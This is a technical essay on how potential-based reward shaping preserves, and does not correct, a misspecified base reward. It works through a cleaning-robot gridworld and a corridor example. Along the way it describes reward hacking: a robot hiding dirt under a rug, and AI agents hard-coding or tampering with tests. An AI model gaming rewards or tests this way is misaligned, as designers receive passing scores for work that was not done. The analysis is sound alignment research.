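# Why potential-based reward shaping does not protect against a misspecified base reward

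## Base rewards, shaping terms and two meanings of reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. To speed up learning, potential-based reward shaping adds extra rewards, in a particular mathematical form, that steer the agent towards promising situations. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding rewards of this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

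The guarantee of potential-based shaping covers only the added rewards. If an agent can score better by gaming the designer's original reward than by doing the job, gaming it is still the best behaviour after shaping. This is easy to miss, largely because researchers use the phrase "reward hacking" for two different failures, and potential-based shaping prevents only one of them.

### A cleaning robot and its sensor

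*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) introduces a small simulated world that is enough to define the terms. The floor is a five-by-five grid, with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. A robot can vacuum up dirt, carry one load at a time, and empty it into the bin. It can also cover the dirt with a rug.

The *state* at a given moment consists of what each cell holds, where the robot is, and whether it is carrying anything. An *action* is one of the six things the robot can do (move in one of four directions, vacuum, or cover). A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

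After each action the robot receives a reward. Here the reward comes from a cheap dirt sensor, and the robot gains one point whenever the number of cells that do not read as dirty goes up by one. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which in Osei's experiment lasts forty steps, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

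Osei sets γ to 0.95, so a point that the robot earns immediately counts in full and a point earned ten steps later counts for about 0.6. An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance outcomes. Several policies can tie for the highest. A policy is optimal only for a particular reward, so changing the reward may change which policies are optimal. The return is the learning algorithm's only measure of success.

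This sensor reads a cell as clean when a rug covers the dirt. Covering dirt takes one action and earns one point. Vacuuming it up also earns one point, but the robot must then travel to the bin before it can vacuum anything else. If dirt remains elsewhere, the trip delays the next point, and discounting makes a delayed point worth less. So the policy that earns the most discounted reward from this sensor hides dirt, although the designer wanted the dirt in the bin.

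### Why designers add a shaping term

The robot has to come across dirt before it can learn to do anything with it, good or bad. Early in training it acts more or less at random, and only four of the twenty-five cells ever affect the reward. Most of its early experience therefore contains no reward, so the learning algorithm has little information for distinguishing useful moves from useless ones. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that an agent in a sparse-reward problem may need a great many steps before it observes any reward information.

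The same difficulty comes up in training language models. A model working on a mathematics problem may get a single reward for its final answer and none for its reasoning. Developers often add rewards for the individual steps.

The general remedy is to add a *shaping term*, an extra reward F that guides the agent along the way. If R is the designer's original reward, the agent now learns from R + F. An obvious F for the cleaning robot, a bonus of one point for every step towards the nearest dirt, would work badly. A robot that moves back and forth between two cells would collect twenty bonus points in a forty-step episode, whereas the sensor provides at most four points. The bonus also stops once no exposed dirt is left, which gives the robot a reason to leave some. Ng and colleagues attributed several well-known failures of this sort, including a simulated bicycle that rode in circles, to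 shaping terms that lacked the potential-based form.

In that form the designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, meant to say how promising the state is. The shaping term for a step from state s to state s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The shaping term is the potential of the state the agent arrives in, discounted by one step, minus the potential of the state it left. For a robot that is carrying nothing, Osei sets the potential to minus the distance to the nearest dirt, so it is −3 at three cells away and −2 at two. With γ set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, a step closer earns a point and a step back loses one, so moving back and forth earns nothing overall.

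Ng and colleagues proved that, for F of this form, the policies that are optimal for R + F are exactly those that are optimal for R, a property called *policy invariance*. This holds for any potential the designer chooses. A poor choice can hinder learning, as Adamczyk and colleagues warn, but it cannot change which policies are optimal. However, the formula does not depend on what R should have been.

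### Objective, base reward and shaped reward

Three things are now in play, and it is easy to run them together.

The *intended objective* is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not any reward measures it. For the cleaning robot, it is dirt in the bin. Osei can count deliveries to the bin because the world is artificial, but withholds that count from the agent during training. Outside constructed examples, designers often have no such count.

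The *base reward is* the reward that the designer wrote down, or had a system learn from data, before adding any shaping term. Here it is the sensor's points. It is also a *proxy reward*, because the points stand in for the intended objective and can differ from it. It is also *misspecified*, meaning that the policy that maximizes it is not a good one by the intended objective.

The *shaped reward* is the base reward plus the shaping term, R + F, and it is what the learning algorithm works with.

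In an *exploit of the shaping term*, the agent collects shaping reward at the expense of the base reward, as the rocking robot does. In an *exploit of the base reward*, the agent scores well on the base reward at the expense of what the designer wanted, as the robot with the rug does. The two look much alike from the outside, since in both cases the score is high and the floor is dirty, but they need very different fixes. Recasting the naive bonus in potential-based form removes the incentive to rock to and fro, but it leaves the sensor's points in place, and the robot still earns more of them by using the rug.

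### One phrase, two failures

People who write about shaping mostly use "reward hacking" to mean exploiting the shaping term. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) define it in the abstract of *BAMDP Shaping* as convergence to behaviours that maximise composite rewards "to the detriment of real rewards", where the composite reward is the shaped reward and the "real" reward is the base reward. They prove that a generalised potential-based term, whose potential may depend on everything the agent has experienced so far, is immune to reward hacking under stated conditions. This claim is correct under their definition.

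*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) applies the same usage to language models, with reward hacking meaning that the agent optimises F at the expense of R. An earlier paper from the same group, *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), presents a way to convert an arbitrary extra reward into a form that an agent cannot "hack" once it has converged to an optimal policy.

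It is reasonable for these researchers to take the base reward as given. They study how to learn a stated task faster without changing it, and for that purpose R defines the task.

Writers on AI alignment, the study of whether AI systems do what people intend, use "reward hacking" for problems with the base reward itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes AI agents that hard-code the answers to automated tests of their programs or tamper with the tests. These failures can occur without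 a shaping term. When training scores a program by its tests, for example, the test results are the base reward.

The phrase "true reward" also means different things in the two literatures. Lidayan and colleagues describe adding pseudo-rewards to the "true rewards", by which they mean the base reward. Skalse and colleagues contrast the true reward with the proxy, so they mean the intended objective. For the cleaning robot, "true reward" would mean the sensor's points in the first paper and the dirt in the bin in the second.

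Forbes and colleagues write that one of their methods, a relative of potential-based shaping, "provably prevents reward hacking", and they describe optimising the automatically checked reward as the ultimate goal. Their data consist of exam questions with known answers, where it is fairly safe to treat that reward as the goal. This is much less safe in coding, which they also name as a typical use of such rewards. A guarantee of this kind means that the step-by-step scores cannot make it worthwhile for a model to fail the tests, but it does not stop the model from passing them by hard-coding the expected outputs.

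### How the guarantee gets misread

A textbook example shows how easily a reader can mistake one meaning for the other. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) introduces reward shaping and then warns, under the heading "Reward Hacking", that an agent with a badly designed F will chase the auxiliary signal and ignore the "global objective". Roitman then offers potential-based shaping as the remedy and lists among its guarantees that the agent "cannot exploit loops to hack the reward".

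This is essentially correct as a statement about F. The shaping terms cancel exactly around a loop only when γ is 1. Discounting leaves a remainder, but it cannot change which policy is optimal. The term "global objective" is misleading, however, because the theorem is about R, the original reward. A reader who takes the term to mean what the designer really wanted will infer a much stronger result than anyone has proved.

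Roitman's example from language models can suggest the stronger reading. A model rewarded for sounding confident might learn to open every answer with "Absolutely!", whether or not the answer is accurate. If the developers reward confidence as an extra, on top of a base reward for accuracy, the model is exploiting the shaping term, and the potential-based form removes the incentive. But if human raters liked confident answers, and a reward model (a network trained on their judgements to score outputs) learned that preference, then the preference is part of the base reward, and policy invariance preserves it along with the rest of that reward. Roitman does not specify which case is meant, and the example fits both.

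In the next chapter, "reward hacking" has a different meaning. Roitman's running example is a medical system in which one model gives advice and a "Safety Critic" scores it. The critic's score is the base reward, and there is no shaping term. The defences against reward hacking are now rule-based checks, such as for excessive insulin doses, and a constraint that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. These defences are sensible, but they are different in kind from potential-based shaping. A reader who remembers from a few pages earlier that reward hacking has a mathematical cure could still think that the cure applies here.

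Research papers also mix the two usages, sometimes through their citations. Adamczyk and colleagues write that arbitrary changes to a reward may lead to reward "hacking" that harms the original task. For further examples, they cite Skalse and colleagues, who study the gap between a proxy and the intended objective. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) presents a method that gives a language model a bonus reward for varied answers. It defines reward hacking in terms of failing to solve the intended task, but the danger it discusses is that the model will over-exploit the bonus and neglect the primary reward.

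Some authors distinguish the two. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) lists poorly designed shaping as one source of misspecification, and notes that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy if they are not potential-based. It then treats the difficulty of specifying the final outcome as a separate challenge. Osei likewise claims only that potential-based shaping cannot introduce a *new* divergence between the proxy and the true objective. The divergence Osei built into the sensor exists before any shaping is added.

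## What the invariance theorem proves, and about which reward

Policy invariance relates two learning problems that have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor γ, but different rewards. The agent earns R in the original problem and R + F in the shaped one, where F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that adding an F of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged (sufficiency), and that no other kind of added reward guarantees this for every environment and every base reward (necessity). Designers rely mostly on sufficiency. Its proof takes only a few lines and depends very little on what R is.

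### A corridor with two ends

A simpler relative of the cleaning robot makes the proof easy to check by hand. A robot stands at position 0 in a corridor whose positions run from −3 to 3. Each action moves it one position left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. At −3 it removes some dirt, and at 3 it hides the dirt instead. The base reward is a proxy that overrates hiding:

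| End of the corridor | Result | Proxy reward | Worth by the intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | dirt removed | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | dirt hidden | 10 | 0 |

No other move earns anything, and γ is 0.9.

Each end is three moves from the start, so discounting multiplies the reward there by at most 0.9² = 0.81. Under the proxy, walking straight to the dirt has a return of 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, and walking straight to the hiding place has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.10. A detour only delays the reward, and a robot that never reaches an end gets none. The optimal policy for the proxy is therefore to go right and hide the dirt, which returns 1.62 more than walking straight to the dirt. Under the intended objective, walking straight to the dirt still returns 6.48, but walking to the hiding place returns 0.

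Under the proxy reward, even a robot at −1, two moves from removing the dirt, does better to turn round. Carrying on would return 0.9 × 8 = 7.20, while walking back through the start to the other end would return 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The optimal policy goes on to remove the dirt only if the robot is at −2.

### How the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to a last state s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

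[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every state between the first and the last contributes twice. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) for arriving in s₁, and then loses γ times Φ(s₁) for leaving it, so the two amounts cancel. The same happens at s₂ and at every later state except the last. Mathematicians call a sum of this kind *telescoping*, since it collapses to its two ends:

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

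Let G be the return under the base reward and G′ the return under the shaped reward. As Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs*, it follows that

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes under conditions given below, leaving G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the start state is random, every policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the start states. Subtracting the same amount from every policy's expected return doesn't change which policy's is highest, and this completes the proof of sufficiency.

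Now suppose that the corridor's designer wants the dirt removed and chooses a potential to match. It is 8 at −2, 6 at −1, 4 at the start, 2 at position 1, and 0 at position 2 and at both ends. This is about as clear a hint as a potential can give. The shaped rewards for the two direct walks are:

| Walk | First move | Second move | Third move | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, removing the dirt | 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 | 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2 | 8 + 0 − 8 = 0 | 1.4 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0 = 2.48 |
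| Right, hiding the dirt | 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | −2.2 − 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 4.10 |

Over the first two moves, shaping adds points for the robot that walks left and subtracts them for the robot that walks right. The third move cancels this difference. Both returns end up exactly 4 points lower than without shaping, because the starting state has a potential of 4, so hiding the dirt still has the higher return by 1.62.

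A different potential would not help, because the gap of 1.62 between the two returns comes from the base reward alone. If Φ(0) = c, the returns become 6.48 − c and 8.10 − c, however the designer sets the potential at the positions in between.

The same sum shows why the shaping reward that discounting leaves around a loop is harmless, a point Bahrpeyma (2026) makes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose Φ(0) is −4. A robot that steps from 0 to a neighbouring position and back gains (γ² − 1)Φ(0) = 0.76 points of shaping reward. Repeating the loop doesn't increase the robot's total shaping reward, which is 4 points for the whole episode on every route. After one loop, the robot has only 3.24 points left to collect, and it has delayed the base reward by two moves.

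Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so the differences between returns don't change. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the theorem's guarantee from the optimal policy to the order of returns for all policies.

### What has to hold at the end of an episode

The proof holds only if the term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. In a task that never ends, it does if γ is below 1 and the potential Φ is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero as T grows. In a task that ends, the usual remedy is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state, as in the corridor.

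Leaving out this step can break the guarantee. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two terminal states, one with a base reward of 100 and the other with none. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 10 to the good state, 1,000 to the worthless one, and 0 to the agent's current state. The shaped rewards are then 100 + 10γ for entering the good state and 1,000γ for entering the worthless one, so the worthless state gives the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

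The term is left over because the episode stops before the cancellation is complete. Jenner and colleagues model a terminal state as one in which the agent stays forever, so the shaping continues after arrival. Each further step subtracts (1 − γ)Φ(s_T) from the agent's reward, and with discounting these subtractions add up to exactly the leftover term. If a program ends the episode on arrival, it never makes these subtractions, and the agent keeps the last potential as a bonus.

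In the corridor, such a mistake could even help. If the designer left Φ(3) at zero and set Φ(−3) above 2.22, the leftover 0.729 × Φ(−3) would exceed the gap of 1.62 and make removing the dirt the optimal policy. But the designer would then have added a lasting reward for reaching −3, which changes the task. The fix works only because the theorem's condition fails.

Grześ adds that an episode with a fixed time limit can end in almost any state. The state the agent is in when time runs out counts as terminal and must have a potential of zero, but the same state can keep its ordinary potential when the agent passes through it earlier. This applies to the cleaning robot, whose episodes stop after forty steps.

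When γ is 1, Ng and colleagues also require that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further rewards. Otherwise returns might be infinite, and comparing them would make no sense.

The basic theorem also assumes that Φ stays fixed throughout training. Bahrpeyma describes Devlin and Kudenko's extension to potentials that change during training. The potentials still cancel if each step uses the old state's potential as of when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential as of when the agent arrives.

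### The same result, one action at a time

Telescoping compares whole walks. Many learning algorithms instead estimate, for each state and action, the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. This quantity is the *Q-value*, Q(s,a), and an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in each state. In the original problem the Q-values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

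Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

The proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* starts by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides. On the right it also adds γΦ(s′) and takes it away again, which changes nothing:

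Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two potentials next to R are the shaping term F. Writing Q′(s,a) for Q(s,a) − Φ(s) gives

Q′(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + F(s,a,s′) + γ max Q′(s′,a′) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. Under the conditions above it has only one solution, so the Q-values of the shaped problem must be

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

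The subtracted amount depends only on the state, so all the actions in a given state lose the same amount and keep their order. Before shaping, going left from position −1 of the corridor has a Q-value of 7.20 and going right has 7.29. The designer's potential there is 6, so the shaped values are 1.20 and 1.29, and the robot still does better to turn round and go right.

This also explains why the potential has to be a function of the state. If it could also depend on the action, shaping could lower the values of actions in the same state by different amounts and change their ranking. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes such a case. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any added reward into a potential over states, actions and time, and Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

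Ng and colleagues point out that the identity holds for the Q-values of any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. Learning speed is a separate matter, and Wiewiora addresses it in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, which proves that shaping works like changing the learner's initial Q-values.

### Where the base reward enters

The base reward R is given in the theorem, and "optimal" means optimal for R. In the telescoping argument, R appears only inside the original return G, which is the same on both sides of the equation. In the Bellman argument, R appears once on the right-hand side, and the subtraction leaves it unchanged next to F. The conclusion is again about the policies that are optimal for R.

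R must be the same function in both problems and depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. It should also be bounded so that returns are finite. The corridor's proxy meets these requirements, as would almost any reward a designer could write down by mistake. The proof includes no comparison of R with anything outside the problem, such as what the designer wanted.

The proof assumes little about R. If the designer had typed a minus sign in front of both rewards in the corridor, reaching either end would lose points, and the optimal policy would be to wander forever, doing nothing useful. Every step of the proof would still hold. Under potential-based shaping, wandering would return −c, walking left −6.48 − c and walking right −8.10 − c, so wandering would remain optimal.

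The field's vocabulary can make this easy to miss. Bahrpeyma describes the results on policy invariance as concerning "safety", and defines a safe shaping signal as one that leaves the task's solution unchanged. The task here is whatever R rewards. Bahrpeyma's introduction lists imperfect proxies among the common faults of rewards, but in the survey's theory, the base reward is the reference objective.

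In *Shaping*, lecture slides for a Brown University course, Parr (2024) reassures designers who pick a terrible potential that "damage is limited because optimal policy remains unchanged". That is fair when the base reward is good. In the corridor, though, the base reward is misspecified, so the optimal policy that shaping leaves unchanged is the one that does the damage.

The error lies in treating the theorem as evidence about R, not in the theorem itself. To find out whether the corridor's robot will clean the floor, a reader has to look at the numbers 8 and 10, which do not depend on Φ.

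### What the necessary half does and does not rule out

The necessary half of the theorem is easy to overstate. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting input features for classifiers, restates it in full: if F is not potential-based, then there exist some transition probabilities and some base reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original. For a given F, this guarantees harm only in some combination of environment and base reward. F may be harmless in the combination the designer has.

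Suppose the corridor's designer adds a bonus of 1 point for the move from 0 to 1, and nothing else. No potential produces this bonus. Moves between 0 and −1 earn no bonus in either direction, so Φ would have to satisfy both 0.9Φ(−1) = Φ(0) and 0.9Φ(0) = Φ(−1), which is possible only if Φ(0) and Φ(−1) are zero. The move from 1 back to 0 earns no bonus either, so Φ(1) must also be zero. The bonus for moving from 0 to 1 would then be 0 instead of 1.

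Even so, the bonus does not change the corridor's optimal policy at any position. The robot could step back and forth between 0 and 1 to collect the point repeatedly, but this returns only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) = 5.26, while walking straight to the hiding place now returns 9.10.

If the two base rewards are halved, to 4 and 5, and the bonus stays the same, walking straight to the hiding place returns 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, so going back and forth forever becomes the best policy. The shaping term is the same in both cases, and only the base reward differs. The necessity half of the theorem guarantees that every shaping term that is not potential-based fails in at least one case like this.

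In the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues write that any transformation other than potential-based shaping "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the problem. Their proof supposes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves, so a robot might jump from any position to any other. Jenner and colleagues reached the same conclusion from much weaker premises. They assume only that, wherever two different next states are possible, separate actions could lead to each of them. A designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are, can therefore still use only potential-based terms if the guarantee is to cover every arrangement of walls.

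A designer who fully knows the environment and the base reward can use more than potential-based shaping without changing the optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policies of one known environment. A changed reward qualifies if each state can be assigned a value that, under the changed reward, the originally optimal actions attain exactly and all other actions fall short of. Potential-based shaping always passes this test, and so do many other changes, including the 1-point bonus in the original corridor.

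Bahrpeyma complains that people sometimes read the necessity half of the theorem as a requirement that all useful shaping be potential-based, and reviews several methods that go beyond it. One of them, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, uses the agent's own value estimates to correct an added reward during training, so that the actions optimal for the base reward stay tied for best and all others stay worse. Such methods widen the range of shaping terms a designer can use, but these terms still protect only the optimal policy for R.

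The word "suboptimal" in the 1999 abstract likewise means suboptimal for R. By that standard, an extra reward that got the robot in the corridor to remove the dirt would count as a failure, because the robot would give up 1.62 points of proxy return to do it.

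## What shaping leaves unchanged between a proxy and the intended objective

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's return, so it preserves the proxy's whole ranking of policies, including its mistakes. Shaping therefore doesn't correct the ranking of suboptimal policies, which matters because training often stops short of an optimal one. If the proxy ranks a robot that hides most of the dirt above one that removes most of it, the shaped proxy does too.

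### Hackable pairs before and after shaping

The comparison is easiest if the intended objective is itself written as a reward, like the worth of each end of the corridor. Let J_P(A) be the expected return of policy A under the proxy, and J_I(A) its expected return under the intended reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies A and B satisfies both

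J_P(B) > J_P(A) and J_I(B) < J_I(A).

For a given set of policies, a proxy reward and an intended reward are *hackable* if switching from some policy A to another policy B raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one. If the set contains no such policies, the rewards are *unhackable*. In the corridor, suppose A walks left to remove the dirt and B walks right to hide it. Switching from A to B raises the proxy return from 6.48 to 8.10 and lowers the intended return from 6.48 to 0, so the two rewards are hackable.

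Now add a potential-based term to the proxy. Let J_S be the expected return under the shaped proxy, and c the average potential of the start states. Then:

1. J_S(A) = J_P(A) − c, and J_S(B) = J_P(B) − c.
2. Therefore J_S(B) − J_S(A) = J_P(B) − J_P(A).
3. Therefore J_S(B) > J_S(A) exactly when J_P(B) > J_P(A).

Shaping the proxy does not change J_I, so the shaped proxy and the intended reward are hackable exactly when the unshaped proxy and the intended reward are. The argument applies to each pair of policies separately, so it holds for any set of policies.

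### Why almost every proxy is hackable

To show how easily a proxy becomes hackable, Skalse and colleagues describe a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The intended reward is one point per room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen's one point can cancel a one-point gain on the proxy but cannot outweigh it.

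That proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails. This earns half a point on average under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing under the proxy and one point under the intended reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy return and lowers the intended one, so the pair is now hackable.

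The main theorem of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* generalises this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, but the first matters more here because a reward and its shaped version always rank policies identically.

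The theorem holds because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Only two moves in the corridor earn anything. Let x be the expected discounted number of times that the robot enters the left end, and y the same for the right end. Then

J_P = 8x + 10y and J_I = 8x.

Each policy is a point (x, y), and policies with equal return lie on a straight line. The lines of equal proxy return slope downwards, while the lines of equal intended return are vertical, so they cross. At a crossing point with other policies on every side, lowering x by 0.01 and raising y by 0.01 increases the proxy return by 0.02 and reduces the intended return by 0.08. Such a move is impossible only if the two sets of lines are parallel and both returns rise in the same direction, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.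 Shaping with the designer's potential turns J_P into 8x + 10y − 4, which changes the return assigned to each line but not its slope.

Discarding the bad policies does not avoid this result, because the argument only requires the remaining set to contain some policy and all policies close to it. Skalse and colleagues show that the result also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, they state however that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided at least two policies differ in their visit frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit frequencies not all lie on a single line. If they do, any two non-constant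 rewards rank the policies either identically or in exactly opposite orders.

### Which changes to a reward keep the ranking

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) shows that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by a combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. So if a shaped proxy ranks policies exactly as the intended objective does, the unshaped proxy does too.

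In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues work out which changes to a reward go unnoticed by someone who sees only its optimal policies, say, or only comparisons between episodes. Potential-based shaping is one class of change among several:

| What someone computes from the reward | Does potential-based shaping leave it unchanged? |
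|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Yes |
| The ranking of all policies | Yes |
| The behaviour of a noisy agent that favours better actions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Yes, if all start states have the same potential |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | No |

The noisy agent is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means it picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal Q-value and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. At position −1 of the corridor, the Q-values are 7.20 for going left and 7.29 for going right. With β at 10, the agent turns round and goes right 71% of the time. Shaping lowers both Q-values by 6, so the probability of going right stays at 71%.

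Fragments of a walk are different because they end before the potentials cancel. A single move from the start earns nothing in either direction under the corridor's proxy, but under the shaped proxy it earns 1.4 to the left and −2.2 to the right. Someone who checked the shaped reward one move at a time would conclude that it favours removing the dirt, which is false for every complete walk.

### Distances that disregard shaping

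Researchers who learn rewards from data need to know how far a learned reward is from the intended one, but comparing the raw numbers is a poor way to measure this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that doubling a reward changes its numbers but not its ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same numbers but rank policies in opposite orders. Shaping can also make the comparison misleading, since a designer could choose a potential that brings the proxy's numbers closer to the intended ones without changing which policies are optimal under the proxy.

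Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore remove the shaping before they measure anything. Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), replaces each reward R by

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ],

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s by one point lowers the reward for leaving s by one point. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues prove that shaping either reward, or both, leaves this distance exactly the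 same.

They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising one reward instead of the other, provided the distance covers the transitions that the optimal policies make. Skalse and colleagues object that this bound does not scale with the range of returns that policies can achieve in the environment. EPIC also does not remove redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that two rewards that differ only by redistribution, which is harmless, can have an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1.

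STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics remove shaping and redistribution, then divide each reward by its size and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss.

One way to standardise a reward is to choose any fixed reference policy, let V(s) be its expected return from state s, and replace the reward for each move by the average of

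R(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

This is what the agent gains or loses by making one particular move and then going back to the reference policy. Shaping changes V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. For the corridor, take "always go left" as the reference policy. Moves to the left then all standardise to zero, and moves to the right come out as follows:

| Move to the right | Shaped proxy, raw | Proxy, standardised | Shaped proxy, standardised | Intended reward, standardised |
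|---|---|---|---|---|
| From −2 | −2.60 | −1.52 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| From −1 | −2.40 | −1.37 | −1.37 | −1.37 |
| From 0 | −2.20 | −1.23 | −1.23 | −1.23 |
| From 1 | −2.00 | −1.11 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| From 2, hiding the dirt | 10.00 | 4.75 | 4.75 | −5.25 |

The proxy and the intended reward differ on one move, the one that hides the dirt, and shaping does not change that difference. With each standardised column scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance between two columns ranges from 0, for identical rankings, to 2, for opposite ones. The proxy and the shaped proxy are both 1.77 from the intended reward. Another reference policy could give a different distance, but it would still be the same for both.

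In practice the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be rough. Skalse and colleagues compared rewards for a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target. They estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the original reward and a randomly shaped copy, although the true distance is zero, and 1.71 between the original and its negation. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the distance under their estimation method. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with the shaped copy closest. In a larger test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) keeps the basic requirement that a direct comparison should treat rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent, and calls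 it crucial.

Potential-based shaping preserves the base reward's ranking of policies, whether or not that ranking is the intended one. If the base reward is wrong, the shaped reward is wrong by the same amount and about the same pairs of policies.

### What survives under weaker definitions

If almost every proxy is hackable, proving that a shaped proxy is still hackable may add little. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts any policy that does well on the intended objective and badly on the proxy, however unlikely an agent is to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will almost certainly not solve climate change, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank such a policy low. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from a guarantee of hacking.

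Experiments support this. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated small environments with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and optimised the proxies with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return fell below a level it had reached under weaker pressure. The rest showed no such drop, although nearly all of these pairs would count as hackable.

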